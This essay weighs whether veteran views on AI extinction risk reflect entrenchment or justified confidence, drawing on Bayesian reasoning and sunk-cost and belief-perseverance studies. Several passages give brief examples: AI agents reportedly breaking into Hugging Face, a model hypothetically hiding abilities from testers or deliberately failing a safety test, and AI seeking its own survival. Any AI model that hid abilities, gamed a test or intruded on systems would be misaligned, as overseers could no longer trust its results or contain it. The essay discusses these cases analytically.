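# Entrenchment or justified confidence: judging a view of AI risk after years invested in it

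## The question, the two camps and the terms

For more than a decade, people have argued about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Many of them have given the same answer the whole time and have built careers, institutes, companies or reputations on it. An outsider who cannot check the technical argument has to decide how much weight to give such a person's confidence. Ten or twenty years of study may justify it, or the person may have invested too much in the view to give it up. That person faces the same question and is, if anything, in a worse position to answer it.

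A quarrel in the autumn of 2026 between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander shows how the question comes up. Pinker had voiced scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios in a 2018 book. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) compares Pinker's remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 on the limits of language models with later models, and tells Pinker he is "just being stubborn". According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report on Pinker's side of the exchange, he concedes that he underestimated how capable large language models would become, but still holds that people exaggerate the risk of extinction.

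Something similar happened on the other side. After OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many users in August 2025, a journalist asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety whether recent setbacks had altered their views. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that most had moved their dates for dangerous AI slightly later but were as committed as ever. Pinker and the interviewees each revised something and kept their conclusion. A careful thinker would do that if a side claim failed and the main one survived, but so would someone who could not bear to give up the main one.

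### The two camps

An AI risk thesis is a settled public view on how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, whether the answer is high or low. The alarmed camp holds that the risk is substantial and should shape policy now. In a typical statement of this view, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned of the risk for years, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that if humanity builds superintelligent AI with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Estimates within the camp vary widely. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which run from one in five to one in three. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure as 99%. Membership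 in the camp does not depend on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence", so a person can push the expected arrival back by ten years and consistently stay in the camp.

The dismissive camp holds that the risk is negligible, fanciful or a distraction. Its members get there by two quite different routes.

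Some doubt that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous. Pinker has argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to a superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by having to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

Others accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that it is dangerous. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator interviewed by Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, expects AI systems to start improving themselves within a year and thinks they may already be smarter than any individual human. He puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because in a market with many AIs, where somebody has to pay for every data centre, no single one can take control of the future. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta,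 makes a similar argument about accidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that badly designed containment was to blame when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Meindertsma and Ivanov, two campaigners from the alarmed camp, have collected other arguments, including that AI will be well-behaved by default and that its makers will not build it unless they can make it safe. They also mention people who expect machines to replace humanity and approve of this.

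The split matters because different evidence bears on each group. If a model proves a hard theorem, that counts against the view that machines would never get that far, but not against the view of Narayanan, who expected it.

Plenty of people belong to neither camp. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a news agency overview of the field, describes "warring camps" with "a cautious middle" between them. Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning; 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Tone is also a poor guide to which camp someone belongs to. The line under the headline of Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) grants that "the dangers of AI are real", and he counts bioterrorism and cyberattacks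 among them. He belongs with the dismissive camp only on the narrower question of extinction.

The two camps disagree mostly about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates between opposing experts, found that disputes about existential risk are about causes and predictions, and hardly at all about which outcomes would be desirable. It is therefore fair to ask whether someone's confidence has kept up with the evidence, a question that would make little sense if the dispute were about values.

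### Stakes and entrenchment

Psychologists have named several ways past investment might hold a view in place. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. A researcher's fifteen years in a field are gone whether she stays or leaves, and experiments on sunk costs test whether people let such losses influence their choices anyway. Escalation of commitment is investing more in a course of action after signs that it is failing, because of what one has already invested. Belief perseverance is continuing to hold a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Identity-protective cognition is weighing evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a group partly defined by the belief.

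Sunk costs and escalation mainly concern what people do, while the other two terms concern what they believe. Behavior and belief are easy to confuse. Someone's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, which is separate from whether they keep working on it. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may sensibly spend a career trying to prevent it, so her staying in the field is weak evidence about whether her credence has changed.

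A stake is what a person or organisation would lose by changing its view: income, position, reputation, friends or purpose. Entrenchment is confidence that is higher, or changes less, than the evidence warrants because of the holder's stake. Justified confidence is confidence that a person with the same evidence and no stake would share, so the test is to compare the holder with such a person. Neither term depends on whether the view is true, so an entrenched person may be right by luck and a person with justified confidence may be wrong.

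The comparison is difficult to carry out because almost nobody has read twenty years of argument about AI without acquiring a stake in it. The disinterested double therefore has to be approximated, for example by newcomers or by specialists in a neighbouring field. Requiring "the same evidence" creates another difficulty. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip describes three ways in which wanting to believe something affects what people believe: they look for favourable evidence and avoid the rest, they give favourable items too much weight, and they misread which side an item supports. The comparison catches overweighting and misreading, but it can miss selective search, since a person who has read only her own side may be exactly as confident as her reading warrants. Any judgment of her confidence therefore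 also has to consider what evidence she looked for.

### How far evidence should move a view

"More than the evidence warrants" needs a measure, and Bayes' rule supplies one. It is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9: one chance that the claim is true against nine that it is false. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable the observation is if one claim is true than if its rival is. The rule is then a multiplication:

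new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a credence of 10%, and an event occurs that had a 60% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is three chances in twelve, so the credence should rise from 10% to 25%. Somebody who goes only to 15% has moved in the right direction and not far enough, which is called under-reaction. (The starting figure is an ordinary one. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.)

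By the same arithmetic, someone whose credence barely moves may still be responding properly to evidence. A person at 99% has odds of 99 to 1. Equally strong contrary evidence, with a ratio of one third, lowers those odds to 33 to 1 and the credence to about 97%. That person has moved only two points despite taking the evidence at full strength, so a small change near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of entrenchment. A credence of exactly zero, however, can never change, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. When Shapira asked Narayanan to imagine an incident far more shocking than the one at Hugging Face, Narayanan answered that he expected far crazier things to happen and still ruled out the death of all humans. If he means literally zero, no observation could raise his credence.

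The camps disagree about the likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule does not supply. LeCun regards the Hugging Face break-in as the product of poor engineering, something one would expect whether or not AI threatens anybody's survival, so for him the ratio is close to 1. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, counts the same episode among signs that the threats are mounting. Both can apply the rule correctly and reach very different conclusions. A stake in one view can also influence the ratio a person chooses, without leaving any error for a critic to point to.

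### Why neither long service nor a motive settles it

Years of immersion should make a person better informed, but they also give the person more to lose. Field's survey shows that the two go together. It asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety ideas, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very capable AI would probably seek some of the same things, such as its own survival, whatever its final goal. Respondents who worried least knew such ideas least, while the most concerned knew them better and were more likely to work as safety researchers. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks an average of 1.57, compared with 3.57 for people in industry.

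The pattern fits equally well if the unworried have not done the reading, if a job in AI safety makes people worried, or if worried people seek out both the job and the reading. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. This one is also small. A tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship. Both sides also have relevant knowledge, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with everyday machine learning. An engineer with twenty years in industry knows a great deal about how real systems fail, and that experience provides many reasons to think that they fail harmlessly.

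Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes a school music contest where the man in the next seat says that Aksel played best, then turns out to be Aksel's father. His opinion loses most of its weight. But if he also judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students, the listener no longer has good grounds for calling him biased. Being Aksel's father still inclines him to favour Aksel, but his training counteracts this. Nearly all veterans of the AI debate are in the father's position, and their years of involvement show only that both their inclination to favour their own view and whatever counteracts it are probably strong.

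Worsnip explains how a motive has some bearing on what to believe. One of his cases is a billionaire who has sincerely concluded, on sophisticated grounds, that income tax is theft. The belief's convenience is some evidence that the billionaire's interests helped produce it. Reasoning shaped by interests usually involves misjudging the evidence, so the convenience is also some evidence that his confidence is too high, and he ought to lower it. Worsnip does not say that the billionaire must abandon the belief or that it is false.

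Other philosophers object that an argument's strength does not depend on who profits from it, and that one should simply reassess the argument. Worsnip replies that whatever biased the first assessment will also bias the second. The objection has force for anyone who can check an argument independently, since a proof is no worse for coming from an interested party. But Worsnip's case seems stronger for an outsider who has to take much of the AI debate on trust.

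Likelihood ratios show why the discount has a limit. Suppose a disinterested expert would warn of catastrophe 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a listener's probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 31%. An expert whose salary depends on alarm might give the warning 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% if it were not. That ratio is barely above 1, and the same listener would move only from 10% to about 10.5%. The motive removes nearly all of the warning's value as evidence, but it does not turn the warning into evidence of safety. Someone who reasons "they are paid to say so, therefore it is false" has discounted the testimony too far.

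Each camp makes this charge against the other. LeCun, who has a new AI company of his own, told Forlini that people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the press has barely examined where the warnings of AI company staff come from. On the alarmed side, Ivanov, a psychotherapist, thinks that much of the denial of the risk comes from wishful thinking. Meindertsma and Ivanov add that their own camp has delusions too, and that a pair of sceptics would probably find plenty of them.

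One version of the charge is that AI companies talk up the danger for profit. Alexander answers that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If so, that is good evidence that the profits did not create the belief. But entrenchment is about what keeps a belief in place, and the early warnings don't show whether the profits now help to do that.

Worsnip points out that when people's opinions match their interests on both sides of a dispute, there is reason to suspect both sides. People seldom apply this to themselves. Ballantyne reviews experiments on what psychologists call the bias blind spot: people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal bias. He compares this to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs her reasoning while it still feels sound to her, so she needs a gauge and can't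 rely on rechecking her fuel calculation.

The closest we can come to measuring whether a long-held view on AI risk is entrenched or justified is to apply the same checks, in a set order, to both camps. The first check is how strongly past investment and group loyalty sway judgement in experiments, and how much of that research has been replicated. The second is what this particular person or organisation would lose by changing their view. The third is their record of what they predicted, what happened, and what they did about the difference. Where two honest people could read that record in opposite ways, the last step is to agree on tests, and on what each result would mean, before anyone knows the results.

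## How sunk costs affect decisions and estimates of success

Psychologists first demonstrated escalation of commitment with a business game. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played the chief financial officer of a company with falling income. The company could put an extra $10 million into developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students made the choice themselves, while others read that someone else had made it. All of them then saw the next five years of results for both product lines. In one version, the line that got the money had become profitable while the other was still losing money, and in the other version the results were reversed. The students then divided another $20 million between the two lines however they liked.

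In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a product line that then failed gave it far more of the new money than students who had inherited the same failure. When the first choice had turned out well, it made no difference who had made it. Staw concluded that people were justifying themselves, because putting more money into a bad choice makes it look less foolish, at least for a while.

Later attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021, *Economics and Business Review*) gave Staw's scenario to 425 Polish speakers and excluded those who finished implausibly fast or slowly, leaving 365, a sample half again as large as Staw's. These participants gave more money to whichever line was doing better and showed no sign of escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result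 from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Białek and colleagues also cite older work that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing problem, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

Staw had the students who made the first choice write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish study, reasoning that explaining a choice also makes people remember it better, which would confound the result. But if self-justification drives escalation, writing down the reasons for a choice may help commit a person to it. Anyone who has published arguments about AI risk for fifteen years has written many such justifications, and in this respect is more like Staw's students than the Polish volunteers. The replications can't settle whether this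 difference matters, but they do show that escalation doesn't reliably happen to everyone who has made a bad choice.

### A large effect on action and a small one on belief

Staw measured what people did with money, not what they expected to happen. A student who backed a failing line may have expected it to recover, or may have expected no recovery and hoped to save face. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, came closer to separating these possibilities. Most of their ten experiments were questionnaires for college students in Ohio and Oregon.

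In the best of Arkes and Blumer's sunk cost experiments, respondents imagined being president of an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also undetectable by radar, but much faster and more economical. When asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the research money to finish its own plane, 41 of 48 respondents said yes. Another group read about the same rival, but their company had spent nothing, and an employee was proposing to use the last $1 million of the research budget on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 said yes. They may have thought a plane built for $1 million would be shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer raised the amount to $10 million for a further group. Again, 10 of 60 said yes.

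They then gave the two original stories to new respondents and asked them to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average rating was 41.0 among the 76 people whose company had already paid and 34.0 among the 82 whose company had not.

Having already paid raised the share of people who would build the plane from 17% to 85%, and raised the estimate of success from 34% to 41%. As correlations, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, the effect on action is about 0.68 and the effect on belief about 0.16. Under Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 would produce the same change in belief, and would move someone who gave an AI catastrophe a 10% chance to 13%.

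Even with the money spent, the average respondent gave the plane only a 41% chance of success. If the 48 people who had decided whether to finish it thought the same, many of them voted to complete a plane they expected to lose money.

This is a good reason not to infer a person's credence from their persistence, but a single comparison between questionnaires is weak evidence. Different people supplied the decisions and the estimates, so nobody knows whether those keenest to finish the plane were also the most optimistic. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism encourages further spending, whether the decision to spend produces the optimism, or both. Some of the seven points may not be bias at all, because a nearly complete plane has fewer ways left to go wrong than one not yet started. Later researchers similarly criticized other sunk-cost studies for failing to separate the money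 already spent from how close the project was to completion. The students had also imagined owning the airline for only a minute or two, whereas someone who has spent twenty years on AI risk has a salary, friends and a reputation attached to the view. A questionnaire can't show how much the seven-point difference would grow under those conditions.

Two of the paper's other experiments provide weaker evidence. In one, a university theatre randomly charged season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Each group had only 17 to 19 members, and the difference is statistically significant by the usual threshold only because Arkes and Blumer tested for an effect in one direction. They found no significant difference in the second half of the season.

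In the other, respondents imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more, and then found that both were on the same weekend. Of 61 people, 33 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the larger sunk cost. But when another group was told to imagine they had won their choice of trip from a radio station and spent nothing, 44 of 86 still took the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer suggest this happened because personal involvement is hard to manipulate on paper. It seems at least as likely that people took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, in which case the first result isn't evidence of a sunk cost effect either. When they put the original question to 181 other students, only a third chose Michigan, and those who had studied economics did no better than those who had not.

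### Why people go on paying

Staw's explanation applies only to the person who made the original decision. A successor who inherits the same losses has no earlier decision to justify and should find it easy to stop.

Arkes and Blumer take a different explanation from the economist Richard Thaler. It uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose that one man has won a ticket to a football game and his friend has paid $16 for his. A blizzard begins, and sitting through it would be as bad as losing $9. Suppose also that the pain of a loss grows with its square root, so that the blizzard alone causes 3 units of pain, and that the game gives 3 units of pleasure. The man with the free ticket is then indifferent about going. His friend has already lost $16, which causes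 4 units of pain. Going would raise his loss to $25, or 5 units, so the blizzard adds only 1 unit of pain. The game's 3 units of pleasure outweigh that, so he goes. According to prospect theory, people also especially dislike losses that are certain. Quitting makes the loss certain, while carrying on leaves some chance of escaping it.

Arkes and Blumer think this describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain why a certain loss should be so unpleasant. Their explanation is that stopping means admitting one has wasted the money. In one of their stories, you buy a TV dinner on sale for $3, then pay $5 for an identical one because a friend is coming. The friend cancels when both dinners are hot, and you can eat only one. The choice affects only whether the $3 or the $5 dinner is thrown away. Most respondents had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one.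 *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) reports that Arkes published further evidence in 1996 that people make decisions that avoid appearing wasteful.

The wish to avoid waste can also stop people from spending. In another story, the respondent owns a printing company and has just spent $200,000, either on delivery trucks or on a new printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a much better press for $10,000. Of those who had bought trucks, 77% took the offer, compared with 53% of those who had bought a press. Several people who refused wrote that they already had a good, new, expensive press. Similarly, a person might pass up a better argument because it would make redundant an earlier one they had put a lot of work into, though the experiment didn't test this.

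Personal responsibility seems to strengthen the sunk cost effect without being necessary for it, which counts against self-justification as the whole explanation. When Arkes and Blumer rewrote the plane story to be about a company called Acme, with the respondent only giving an opinion, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. Still, only 2 of 37 people thought Acme should start such a plane from scratch. Arkes and Blumer compared this result with the ski trips, where involvement made no difference, and drew no firm conclusion about the role of responsibility.

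*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled research on the many proposed causes of escalation and compared the theories behind them. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical essay, takes this meta-analysis to show that escalation has several distinct causes. Some of it comes from people protecting their image, some from managers whose interests differ from their employer's, and some from a lack of information or alternatives. Telling people about the bias would address only some of these causes.

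The choice of explanation matters for judging the two AI camps. Under loss framing, people gamble on a long shot and know that it is one. People who want to avoid waste or justify a past choice have a motive to think well of the project, because if it is sound, the money was well spent. Entrenchment is a matter of confidence, so one would expect it from these motives but not from loss framing. The rise in estimates of success fits these motives, but it is too small and has too many other possible explanations to show that they are strong.

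### Real money, and time instead of money

One objection to the hypothetical airline questions is that people would behave better with something real at stake. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, paid people online to count letters in blocks of Latin text. Those who did well enough earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. The new ticket was clearly better, but 62 of 268 people (23%) kept the one they had worked for. Among people who had been given the worse ticket without working for it, 7% kept it. None of the 25 people who simply chose between the two tickets took the worse one.

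This is cleaner evidence than the plane, because the experimenters stated the odds and left participants nothing to misjudge. Owning the ticket accounts for about a third of the effect, and the work seems to account for most of the rest. The effect was limited, however, since more than three quarters of people ignored the work and took the better ticket when the comparison was this plain. Participants who did well on a test of resisting a tempting wrong answer were less likely to keep the worse ticket, whereas Białek and colleagues found that the same kind of test did not predict escalation.

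Ronayne and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire to measure how susceptible people are to sunk costs, and found a correlation of 0.26 between the answers and what the same people did with their tickets. They consider the questionnaire an adequate substitute for the experiment, but the answers account for only about 7% of the variation in behaviour, so hypothetical cases are a rough guide to what people do when the stakes are real. Białek and colleagues cite a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral that found the usual sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but the opposite effect in the same participants' actual behaviour.

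People who work on AI risk have mostly invested time. In 2001 Dilip Soman reported that sunk time affects decisions less than sunk money, partly because people are used to keeping track of money but not hours. If so, a long career would influence a researcher less than the airline studies suggest. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of his studies with 821 Americans, and reviewers accepted the plan before any data were collected. In one study people chose between theatre and concert tickets that they had spent either money or time to get. In another they chose which project to work on, with or without an earlier investment in one of them. The effect sizes below run from 0, for no effect, to 1, and the brackets give the 95% confidence intervals.

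| What the study compared | Soman, 2001 | Petrov and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets: sunk money against sunk time | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.78) | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.45) |
| Projects: money already spent against none | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.52) | 0.23 (0.14 to 0.33) |
| Projects: time already spent against none | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.18) | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.42) |

In the ticket study, time and money still had different effects, but the difference was smaller. In the project study, which is closer to a career, Soman had found no effect of sunk time, but Petrov and colleagues found one at least as large as the effect of money. Soman had also reported that teaching people to think about time as economists do makes sunk time influence their decisions more. The replication did not find this effect, but its participants read a passage, whereas Soman's had attended a class. So there is no good reason to think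 that years spent are harmless because they are not money. There is also no good estimate of their effect, since the participants only imagined having spent the time.

### When it makes sense to carry on

The economist's rule is that only future costs and benefits should count. This rule often favours continuing, though people sometimes hear it as advice to quit. Arkes and Blumer describe how Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. Edison saw that he could make 25% more lamps for 2% more cost, because most of his costs were fixed, and he sold the extra lamps in Europe at a profit. The factory was still useful even though the money spent on it was gone. Similarly, a researcher can't get back her years of training, but she still has the skill they gave her, which may make her next year in the field worth more than a first year in another.

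*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes further arguments from a 2007 paper by the economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon. The main one is that past effort is evidence of how much effort remains. Someone who has searched nine of ten drawers for a key that is certainly in one of them has better reason to search the tenth than to open the first drawer in another room. If instead each failure makes it more likely that the key isn't there, past effort may be a reason to stop. McAfee and his co-authors point out that the amount already invested is irrelevant only in the special case where the chance of success on the next attempt, given failure so far, stays constant.

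A large loss can make the option of continuing a project more valuable, because it suggests that the project's results vary widely. A very good result is then also possible, and one can still stop if the result is bad. A person with little time left also has less time to benefit from the effort of learning something new. A researcher of sixty therefore has more reason to stay in her field than one of thirty, even if both think equally poorly of its prospects.

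Persisting can also help a person's reputation. In experiments, onlookers trusted people who stuck with a losing course more than people who dropped it, and those who stuck with it later behaved more honourably towards others. A scientist who abandons every project at the first bad result will have trouble finding collaborators. Some people also care that their earlier sacrifices were not for nothing, which doesn't seem unreasonable.

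Outsiders often can't easily tell reasonable persistence from escalation. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, thinks escalation starts precisely because people can often recover their losses after a setback by committing more. But these defences don't justify every case of persistence. Nearly a quarter of the people who had earned the worse lottery ticket kept it, even though they had no skill to use, nothing to learn and no partner to impress by keeping it.

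### Pursuing a thesis and believing it

Skill, reputation and a short remaining career can make it wise for a person to keep working on AI risk, but they aren't reasons to be more confident about a catastrophe, because they don't make one more or less likely. Past work should affect a person's estimate of the risk only through what they learned by doing it. Ronayne and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call it the sunk cost effect when past effort changes what someone chooses, and the sunk cost fallacy when the person also believes that the choice is the better one.

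A researcher can be right to become less confident in a hypothesis and also have more reason to keep testing it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that current training methods produce a certain dangerous behaviour, such as models hiding their abilities from testers. She has designed ten experiments. If the behaviour exists, exactly one will reveal it, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the one, so each starts with a 5% chance of finding it. She runs seven and finds nothing.

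Those seven blank results rule out 35 of the 50 percentage points she had given to the behaviour existing, which leaves 15. The 50 points for its not existing remain, so her credence should now be 15 out of 65, or about 23%. The eighth experiment still has its 5 points, now out of 65, so its chance of finding the behaviour is about 7.7%. Her confidence that the danger is real has fallen by more than half, but the eighth experiment is about one and a half times as likely to find the behaviour as the first was. If the first was worth running, the eighth is too, provided it costs no more and the discovery would matter as much.

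She should stay in her job and tell people 23%. A colleague who does the same work is nonetheless entrenched if he has run the same seven experiments and accepts the same assumptions but still says 50%.

Sunk costs can also affect people who dismiss AI risk. An engineer who has spent his career building AI systems may once have put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and now believe it is 5%. He may have good reasons to keep building: the systems are useful, he is good at the work, and he may think he is more careful than whoever would replace him. Those reasons might justify staying, but they don't justify still giving 1% as his estimate.

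The reasons to persist also run out. After nine experiments have found nothing, the researcher's credence is down to about 9%. The tenth has the same 9% chance of finding the behaviour, which is a better chance than any earlier experiment had. If it fails too, on her own assumptions there is nothing left to find, and she would need some other reason to run an eleventh.

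## Belief perseverance and identity-protective cognition: what has held up

The colleague who still says 50% after seven blank experiments has seen the evidence and failed to respond to it. In real cases, such a failure is hard to prove because nobody can say exactly how far the person's credence should have fallen. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, pointed out one situation where the right answer is clear. If all the evidence that produced a belief turns out to be fictitious, the belief should return to its earlier level.

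### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Anderson and his co-authors gave Stanford undergraduates two case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of a failure. Each included the man's answers to a test that asked him to choose between risky and cautious actions. In half the booklets the successful firefighter took risks and the failure played safe, and the other half reversed this. Some students then wrote down why they thought risk-taking was linked to success or failure. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a brave man saving people from a burning building while his colleague stood by. Those who had read the opposite often described a careful man weighing the dangers while an impulsive one put lives at risk.

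The experimenters told the students that they had made up both cases and assigned them at random. The students then gave their own opinions anonymously. They estimated what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' choices would be risky, first on the test as a whole and then on five new questions, and predicted whether four new trainees would succeed.

Each student read a randomly assigned version, so the two sets of students should have ended up with the same average opinion. The table shows how far apart they were in the second of two experiments, which had 60 students in six groups of ten.

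| Gap between the two sets of students | Never told the cases were fictitious | Told, with no explanation written | Told, after writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices on the whole test (largest possible gap 200) | 111.4 | 53.5 | 74.3 |
| Risky choices on new questions (largest possible gap 200) | 80.6 | 36.0 | 67.6 |
| Predictions for new trainees (largest possible gap 8) | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

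Students who wrote nothing kept a little under half of the gap on the first two measures and about 15% on the third, which was not distinguishable from zero. Those who had written an explanation kept between 67% and 84%. The effect of explaining was statistically significant for the three measures combined, but not for the first measure alone.

Anderson and colleagues wrote that the students' theories survived "virtually intact" in their first experiment, in which everyone who read the cases had to explain them. That seems too strong. On the new questions the gap fell from 52.7 to 37.2, and with only ten or twenty students in a group, a real drop of that size could easily fail to reach significance. In the second experiment the debriefing clearly weakened the belief. The evidence supports the more modest claim that people give up part of a discredited belief and keep the rest.

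When the experimenters questioned the students afterwards, all of them could describe the debriefing accurately and none voiced any suspicion, which suggests they believed it. Several thought the invented cases had happened to match the truth. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed warned the experimenters that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although half of the participants had just come to believe it was.

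Another objection is that keeping the belief might be reasonable, because a fictitious case can draw attention to a real cause or remind someone of genuine evidence they had overlooked. Anderson and colleagues accept this for any one student. But the experimenters could push students just as easily toward either view, and the connection between risk-taking and success can't be both more positive and more negative than people first thought. Students who knew that chance had decided which reasons they thought about should have tried to think of reasons for the other side, and apparently few did.

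### What explaining a belief does to it

Anderson and colleagues think an explanation, once formed, no longer depends on the observation that prompted it. Someone who has worked out why early humans would have settled in a region will go on thinking they probably did, even after the fossils that suggested it turn out to be worthless as evidence.

People in both AI camps have spent years doing what these students did for a few minutes. Suppose a researcher reads that a model deliberately failed a safety test. She explains that training rewards models for passing inspection, so a capable model will learn to hide whatever would get it retrained. Then she learns that a software bug produced the result. Her explanation still sounds as good as before, and she may not notice that she now has one less reason to believe it. The same could happen to an engineer who reads that language models can't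 solve a certain type of puzzle, explains that they only imitate text, and later learns that the answer key was wrong.

This differs from a sunk cost. Some students in the first experiment just restated how the two cases illustrated the pattern instead of proposing a general cause. They had put in as much time and effort as the others, but this did not seem to make them hold on to the belief more firmly. If so, people keep a belief because they have a reason that still sounds convincing, and the work they put into it matters much less. This part of the evidence is only correlational, though, and it was weak in the second experiment.

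The researchers who tried and failed to repeat Staw's business game had dropped the written justification. The firefighter study gives some reason to think this omission mattered, though that study measured beliefs and Staw measured spending.

Most of the related experiments that Anderson and colleagues cite come from the same small group at Stanford. In the best known, Ross, Lepper and Mark Hubbard gave people false scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Those told they had done well still rated their ability more highly than the others did after learning that the scores meant nothing. In 2007 Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler, who were outside the original group, found the same effect using false scores on a test of social perception. It appeared after an ordinary debriefing, but not when they also told people that the test itself was fake.

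### Uneven scrutiny, and when it is reasonable

Total discrediting is rare. People more often face mixed evidence, and the usual worry is that they examine the unwelcome part more harshly. Lord, Ross and Lepper tested this in 1979 with 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after adopting the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method produced which result. Students on each side judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. Both sides also said that reading both studies had made them surer of their original view.

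The second finding has held up less well than the first. The students estimated how much their views had changed, which is a poor substitute for measuring the views before and after. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later showed evidence about capital punishment, gun control and the minimum wage to much larger samples. People on both sides generally moved slightly towards the position the evidence supported, so we can't safely assume that contrary evidence makes committed people more extreme.

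Rating an unwelcome study lower can also be reasonable. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that current safety training leaves hidden dangerous habits in AI models, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. Both know that 70% of reports on the subject are sound and give the right answer, while the other 30% are so badly done that their answer is no better than a coin toss. A new report finds no such habits.

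From Ana's point of view, the report could have reached this result in two ways. There was a 14% chance that the habits don't exist and the report is sound (20% of 70%), and a 15% chance that the report is unsound and reached the result by chance (half of 30%). She should therefore think it 52% likely that the report is unsound (15 out of 29). For Ben the two figures are 56% and 15%, so he should think it only 21% likely. They disagree sharply about the report's quality, though neither has made a mistake.

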